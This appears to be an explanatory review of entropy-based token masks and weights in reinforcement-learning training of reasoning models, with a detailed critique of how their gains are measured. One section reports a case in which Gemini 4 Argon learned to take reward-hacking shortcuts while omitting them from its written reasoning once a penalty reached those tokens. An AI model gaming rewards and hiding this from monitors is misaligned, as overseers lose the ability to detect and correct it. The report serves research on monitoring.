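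Documentation does not always specify how a token mask is computed and applied. The training library ms-swift implements the mask of Wang and colleagues as a setting called `top_entropy_quantile`, which its documentation describes as keeping the top 20% of tokens at each sequence position in each batch. Read literally, this compares tokens at the same position in different answers, whereas the original rule uses one threshold for the whole batch. Neither that page nor verl's recipe page for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov specifies the loss denominator, whether the threshold is shared across devices, or how tool output is treated, so comparing results from the two libraries requires checking the code.

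### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning reward through shortcuts instead of doing the task as intended) to the tokens of Gemini 4 Argon's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the case, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes its main figures. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's safety work on the model.

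To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but hacking-associated features of the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The penalty taught the model to write less about its shortcuts without teaching it to stop taking them. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is a more likely cause than a general effect of training.

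Reinforcement learning can train a model not to mention the shortcuts it takes, and this requires no special property of the model. Suppose a grader catches 80% of the shortcuts that the reasoning mentions and 20% of those it does not. Unmentioned shortcuts then earn more reward on average, so the mentions become less likely. Masking the reasoning tokens would remove the direct pressure on them, but training on the other tokens could still change their probabilities through shared parameters.

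The fault in Google's case lay in what the penalty could respond to. The case did not involve an entropy method or a weight on uncertain or unlikely tokens, but it still shows that a signal on the wrong tokens can improve what developers see while making the underlying behaviour worse.

No published study appears to examine how entropy-based masks and weights affect reward hacking. The derivations suggest that they could either increase or reduce it. A newly discovered exploit would often begin with an unlikely token in a rewarded answer. STARE would strengthen that token's reward, while STAPO might remove it if the token were rare enough. Each rule would treat a valid new idea the same way. The nearest experimental evidence is the Skywork trial described earlier, in which masking cut-off answers made them more common.

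Training reward alone may not reveal such a problem. Verma recounts a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

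## What the reported gains in entropy and accuracy show

In papers on token masks and weights, the evidence for a method is usually a higher entropy curve and a better average score on maths tests. Both are weaker evidence than they look, because entropy can rise without the model finding any new solutions, and many of the accuracy gains are no larger than chance can produce.

### What an entropy curve measures

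Papers can report different entropies for the same model because they average differently or use different temperatures. Cui and colleagues average entropy over the tokens of each answer and then over answers, while Hao and colleagues average over all tokens together. If one answer has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.1 nats and another has 1,000 tokens with an average of 0.5, the first method gives 0.30 and the second 0.46. At the position with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, entropy is 0.80 nats at a temperature of 1.0 and 0.48 at a temperature of 0.6.

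The published formulas sum over the whole vocabulary, but generation software often returns probabilities for only the top few candidates. At the earlier long-tailed position, one token has probability 0.8 and a thousand others share the rest. Keeping only the top twenty candidates and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one cuts the entropy there from 1.88 nats to 0.04.

The entropy curve also depends on which questions are used to measure it. Cui and colleagues use training questions. Hao and colleagues found that entropy fell in much the same way on several maths tests, so a training curve is a fair guide to other maths, though it may be a poorer guide to other subjects. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* measured the model's uncertainty about the text of the questions themselves and found that, after training on maths, this uncertainty had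 fallen more for maths questions than for others.

Even a careful measurement of mean entropy is weak evidence of how many solutions a model can find. In a 1,000-token answer, one token might decide between two methods of proof. If the model goes from always choosing one method to choosing each half the time, mean entropy rises by 0.0007 nats. If it instead becomes equally likely to choose either of two synonyms at 100 positions, mean entropy rises by 0.069 nats, a hundred times as much, although the model has found no new proof.

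*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* uses semantic entropy to order training questions from easy to hard. This measure groups answers by their final result and takes the entropy over the groups, so differences in wording don't affect it. But a model that is always right has a semantic entropy of zero, whether it can solve a question by one method or several.

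### Counting distinct solutions

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, propose counting only the entropy of right answers:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = -\sum_o r(o)\,\pi(o)\ln\pi(o)$$

Here $\pi(o)$ is the probability of the whole answer $o$, and $r(o)$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. This effective entropy equals the model's accuracy times the average total surprisal of its right answers. If half the answers are right, and each right answer has 2,000 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.3 nats per token, the effective entropy is 300 nats. It rises to 450 nats if accuracy improves to 75%, or to 600 nats if the right answers become twice as long instead. Neither change requires a new solution, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure mixes accuracy with variety.

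The training method VEPO adds an effective entropy term to the GRPO objective. This term rewards right answers more when they are less likely. VEPO raised average accuracy over six maths tests by 2.2 points on both a 1.5B and a 7B model. A control that gave every right answer the same extra reward gained 0.8 and 1.0 points, so more than a third of the improvement did not depend on the entropy term.

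Fu and colleagues also counted distinct solution strategies. They used the 441 MATH500 questions on which both the GRPO and the VEPO versions of the 7B model had produced at least eight correct solutions in 32 attempts. For each question, they drew eight correct solutions from each model, removed the final answers, and grouped the reasoning by similarity with a text-embedding model. They had set the similarity threshold beforehand, using pairs that human annotators had labelled without knowing which method produced them. The GRPO model used 2.31 distinct strategies per question and the VEPO model used 2.68. The difference of 0.37 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.50) stayed above 0.3 with a different embedding model and with solutions of matched length.

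This is better evidence of variety than an entropy curve because it compares the same number of right answers from each model. The interval reflects variation between questions, not between training runs, and the test leaves out questions that either model rarely solves. Fu and colleagues did not apply the test to the untrained model or to any of the masks and weights in earlier sections, so it is unknown whether those masks and weights produce more distinct solutions.

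### The entropy-reward law

The strongest case for a link between entropy and accuracy is the formula given earlier from verl's documentation:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

In the equation, $R$ is accuracy on held-out maths or code problems, $H$ is policy entropy, and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. Cui and colleagues fitted the equation to runs on 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. None of the runs used a method to keep entropy from falling.

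For Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms gave the same curve. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates.

But if the formula described cause and effect, raising entropy would make the model less accurate. With $a = 0.15$ and $b = 0.60$, for example, the formula gives an accuracy of 33% at an entropy of 0.6, 40% at 0.3 and 45% at zero. The formula describes runs in which the model became more accurate as it became more certain, and learning can cause both changes. Two quantities that change quickly and then level off will also trace a smooth curve when plotted against each other, even if neither affects the other.

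The ceiling $b - a$ therefore describes where runs end when nothing is done to maintain entropy. It can't be used to predict what happens when a mask holds entropy at 0.3, because none of the fitted runs did that. Cui and colleagues also say the pattern is not universal, since others have seen different entropy curves with other models or with off-policy data.

### Higher entropy without higher accuracy

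Experiments that change entropy are a better test of whether it affects accuracy, and several found no gain. Cui and colleagues held entropy steady with an entropy bonus of 0.005, but accuracy was no better than in their other runs. A penalty for moving away from the original model also kept entropy stable, but accuracy fell. When Hao and colleagues raised GRPO's lower clipping limit from 0.8 to 0.9, entropy rose throughout training instead of collapsing, but average accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 44.2% at the 0.8 limit.

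Fu and colleagues similarly found that with Advantage Reweighting, which gives unlikely tokens less weight, token entropy surged after step 150 while accuracy levelled off or fell. Effective entropy was lower than with an ordinary entropy bonus, so they conclude that the extra entropy went into wrong answers. But effective entropy includes accuracy as a factor, so poor accuracy by itself lowers it.

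Their more general argument is that there are far more ways to be wrong than right. If training rewards the entropy of whole answers with strength $\beta$, the ideal policy gives wrong answers a total probability of

$$\frac{N}{N + S\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

where $S$ is the number of possible right answers and $N$ the number of wrong ones. With 2 right and 998 wrong answers, that is 2% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 77% at $\beta = 0.2$. Bonuses on token entropy work differently, but they are similarly sensitive. In the experiments of Cui and colleagues, a coefficient of 0.001 had little effect and 0.01 made entropy explode.

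A model can also improve without losing entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* used a bonus that adapts to the current entropy to keep Qwen2.5-Math-7B near its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of the run without the bonus. The paper also reports that after GRPO training, the model gave high probability to right and wrong answers alike, which makes its confidence a poorer guide to correctness. An entropy bonus reduced this effect, which accuracy scores don't measure, and an entropy penalty made it worse.

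### What happened when other groups reran the methods

Papers that propose a new method often rerun older ones for comparison. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over six maths tests. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* proposes SENT, which trains on easier questions first and restrains updates at low-entropy positions.

| Method | Hao and colleagues, 7B | Hao and colleagues, 14B | SENT paper, 1.5B | SENT paper, 7B | Fu and colleagues, 1.5B | Fu and colleagues, 7B |
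|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.2 | 42.9 | 34.9 | 38.7 | 48.4 | 58.9 |
| Entropy bonus | 44.5 | – | 40.8 | 39.6 | 48.7 | 59.2 |
| 80/20 mask | 44.8 | – | 43.0 | 38.8 | – | – |
| Clip-Cov | 45.7 | 41.2 | 41.9 | – | – | – |
| KL-Cov | 44.4 | – | 40.6 | – | – | – |
| Additive entropy term | 45.1 | 41.0 | 38.2 | – | 46.8 | 58.5 |
| Advantage Reweighting | – | – | – | – | 43.5 | 55.6 |
| GTPO | – | – | – | – | 41.1 | 55.3 |
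| The paper's own method | 48.6 | 45.2 | 44.0 | 42.2 | 50.6 | 61.1 |

Each paper's own method ranks first in every column, and the older methods mostly score within two points of GRPO or below it. In the tests by Hao and colleagues, Clip-Cov scored 1.5 points above GRPO on the 7B model and 1.7 points below it on the 14B model. OPO changes how the advantage is computed and has no entropy rule. It scored 46.4% on the 7B model, higher than any of the older entropy methods.

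The exception is the 1.5B model in the SENT paper, where the 80/20 mask scored eight points higher than GRPO. But GRPO had lowered this model's score from 37.8% before training, so the mask improved on the untrained model by only about five points. On the 7B model in the same paper, the mask and GRPO were level.

Model size explains part of the gap between these results and the original claims. Wang and colleagues gained half a point with the 80/20 mask on their 8B model, so Hao and colleagues' gain of 0.6 points on a 7B model is about what we should expect. Clip-Cov's gain of 1.5 points on the 7B model is also close to the original 1.8, though KL-Cov's fell from 2.0 to 0.2. The largest original gains came from 32B models, which none of these three papers tested. Huang and colleagues reran the mask and KL-Cov on Qwen2.5-32B with eight updates per batch and found gains of 4.2 and 2.7 points.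 GRPO alone gained 1.3 of those points with one update per batch.

Model size cannot explain why Clip-Cov did worse on 14B than on 7B, so settings or chance must also play a part. Hao and colleagues limited answers to 3,072 tokens and the SENT paper to 2,048, whereas Wang and colleagues' masked 8B model averaged 5,508 tokens per answer. Short limits leave little room for a method that works partly by making answers longer. The comparison of two and sixteen updates per batch showed that the number of updates also matters. In the test with a random mask, Clip-Cov's average accuracy was no better than the control's, even on a 7B model.

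### Small tests, few runs and copied baselines

Many of the most striking gains are on the AIME tests, which have 30 questions each. Suppose a model averages 40%, and its success rates on individual questions have a standard deviation of 40 points because it nearly always solves some and almost never solves others. With one answer per question, the standard error of its score is 8.9 points. Averaging 32 answers per question reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers to about 0.9 points. But the 30 questions are a small sample of those that could have been on the test, and this alone gives a standard error of 7.3 points.

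Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the error, because hard questions tend to be hard for both. If the difference in their success rates has a standard deviation of 15 points across questions, the average difference has a standard error of 2.7 points. A gain would then need to exceed about five points to be distinguishable from chance.

Averages over six tests are steadier than scores on a single test, but half of the average comes from the two AIME tests and the AMC test, which together have only 100 of the 1,547 questions. If every question counts equally, Clip-Cov's lead over GRPO in Hao and colleagues' results for the 7B model shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.7. STEER's lead shrinks from 4.4 points to 3.2, which is still substantial.

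Training runs also differ by chance. Fu and colleagues trained GRPO and VEPO three times each and found standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.6 points in the six-test average. Two runs of the same method would therefore often differ by 0.7 points or more. VEPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points in every pair of runs, which is more convincing than a larger gap in a single pair. Hao and colleagues averaged two runs but drew only one answer per question on three of the tests, which adds noise.

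Each method's best checkpoint was also chosen by its score on AIME 2024, one of the six tests. On the 7B model, six of the seven older entropy methods beat GRPO on AIME 2024, but none did on AIME 2025, which was not used to choose checkpoints. Each AIME test has only 30 questions, so this difference could be chance, but it could also be that choosing checkpoints by AIME 2024 inflated the scores on that test.

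Some comparisons use scores copied from other papers. Luo and colleagues mark these scores in their main table. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they copied the scores of all nine competing methods except their own improved version of GRPO, which averaged 49.1%, compared with 43.8% for the copied GRPO score. That 5.3-point difference is as large as STARE's gain over the improved version. The improved version also matched or beat every copied entropy method, so much of STARE's lead over those methods may come from a better training set-up. The fair measure of STARE is its gain over the baseline that Luo and colleagues trained themselves.

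Differences in set-up can change scores far more than the effects under study. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the SENT paper reports a GRPO score of 15.6% on AIME 2024 with answers of up to 2,048 tokens. Fu and colleagues report 33.2% with up to 8,192 tokens, and Luo and colleagues report 50.4% with about 16,000 tokens and a different training set.

### Gains on Qwen models

Most of these experiments use Qwen2.5-Math or closely related models, which respond unusually to reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, 24.1 with rewards for wrong answers, and 29.1 with rewards for correct answers. The random and wrong-answer rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. One explanation is that training brought out the Qwen model's existing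 tendency to reason in computer code, which became more frequent as accuracy rose.

Shao, Li and colleagues attributed the gain from random rewards to clipping, because the gain disappeared when they removed it. A rule that only changes which tokens contribute to the update can therefore raise the score of the model they tested without teaching it any mathematics.

Some of the test questions may also have been in the model's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. The model completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, but never did so on a newer test. When they trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

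Some comparisons are still informative despite contamination, because GRPO and its rivals start from the same model. But a method could score higher by helping the model recall solutions, so gains on newer questions deserve more weight. STARE's gain of 6.1 points on AIME 2025, which was held after Qwen2.5-Math's release, is more persuasive than the same gain on MATH-500 would be. Another reason for caution is that in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, training on about 600 problems worked about as well as training on 17,000, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from abilities the model already had.

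Tests on models unrelated to Qwen are rarer. Hao and colleagues report that STEER raised the average maths score of Llama-3.2-3B from 19.5% to 21.6%, and improved Mistral-7B's scores on two code-editing tests by 0.7 and 1.5 points. Several comparisons include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, but these are not unrelated, because DeepSeek built them by further training Qwen models.

### What pass@k adds

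If entropy methods preserve exploration, their benefit should appear in pass@k more than in average accuracy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* calculated rank correlations between entropy and both scores:

| Test | avg@64 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 |
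| LiveCodeBench | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

On all five maths tests, higher entropy was associated with higher pass@64, but its relation to average accuracy was mostly weak. The pattern did not hold for programming or instruction following, perhaps because the models were trained only on maths.

Average accuracy and pass@32 can move in opposite directions. In Fu and colleagues' 7B runs, GTPO lowered average accuracy by 3.6 points compared with GRPO but raised pass@32 from 77.2% to 78.1%. On the 1.5B model, it lowered both. VEPO raised pass@32 by 1.2 to 1.6 points across its paired runs, less than it raised average accuracy.

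Pass@k can rise without the model finding new approaches. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Increasing $p$ from 2% to 4% raises pass@32 from 48% to 73%, even if every success uses the same method.

Guessing can also raise pass@$k$ when $k$ is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing at random would solve 3% of questions in 32 attempts, 23% in 256 and 64% in 1,024. A model whose guesses vary more is more likely to hit the right answer by chance. STEER's lead in pass@1024 is therefore weaker evidence of better reasoning than a similar lead in pass@32 would be.

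Sampling noise also affects these scores. In the SENT paper, Clip-Cov scored 40.0% at pass@16 and 36.7% at pass@32 on AIME 2025. Pass@32 cannot be lower than pass@16 for a fixed set of answers, so the two figures must come from different samples. The difference of one question gives an idea of how much the scores vary between samples.

Whether exploration widened also depends on the baseline. Most papers compare a method's pass@k with GRPO's, but GRPO can itself lower pass@k. Gains over the untrained model are less consistent. Training on wrong answers alone left pass@256 on MATH unchanged, and ReCo beat the untrained model on Qwen but not on Llama.
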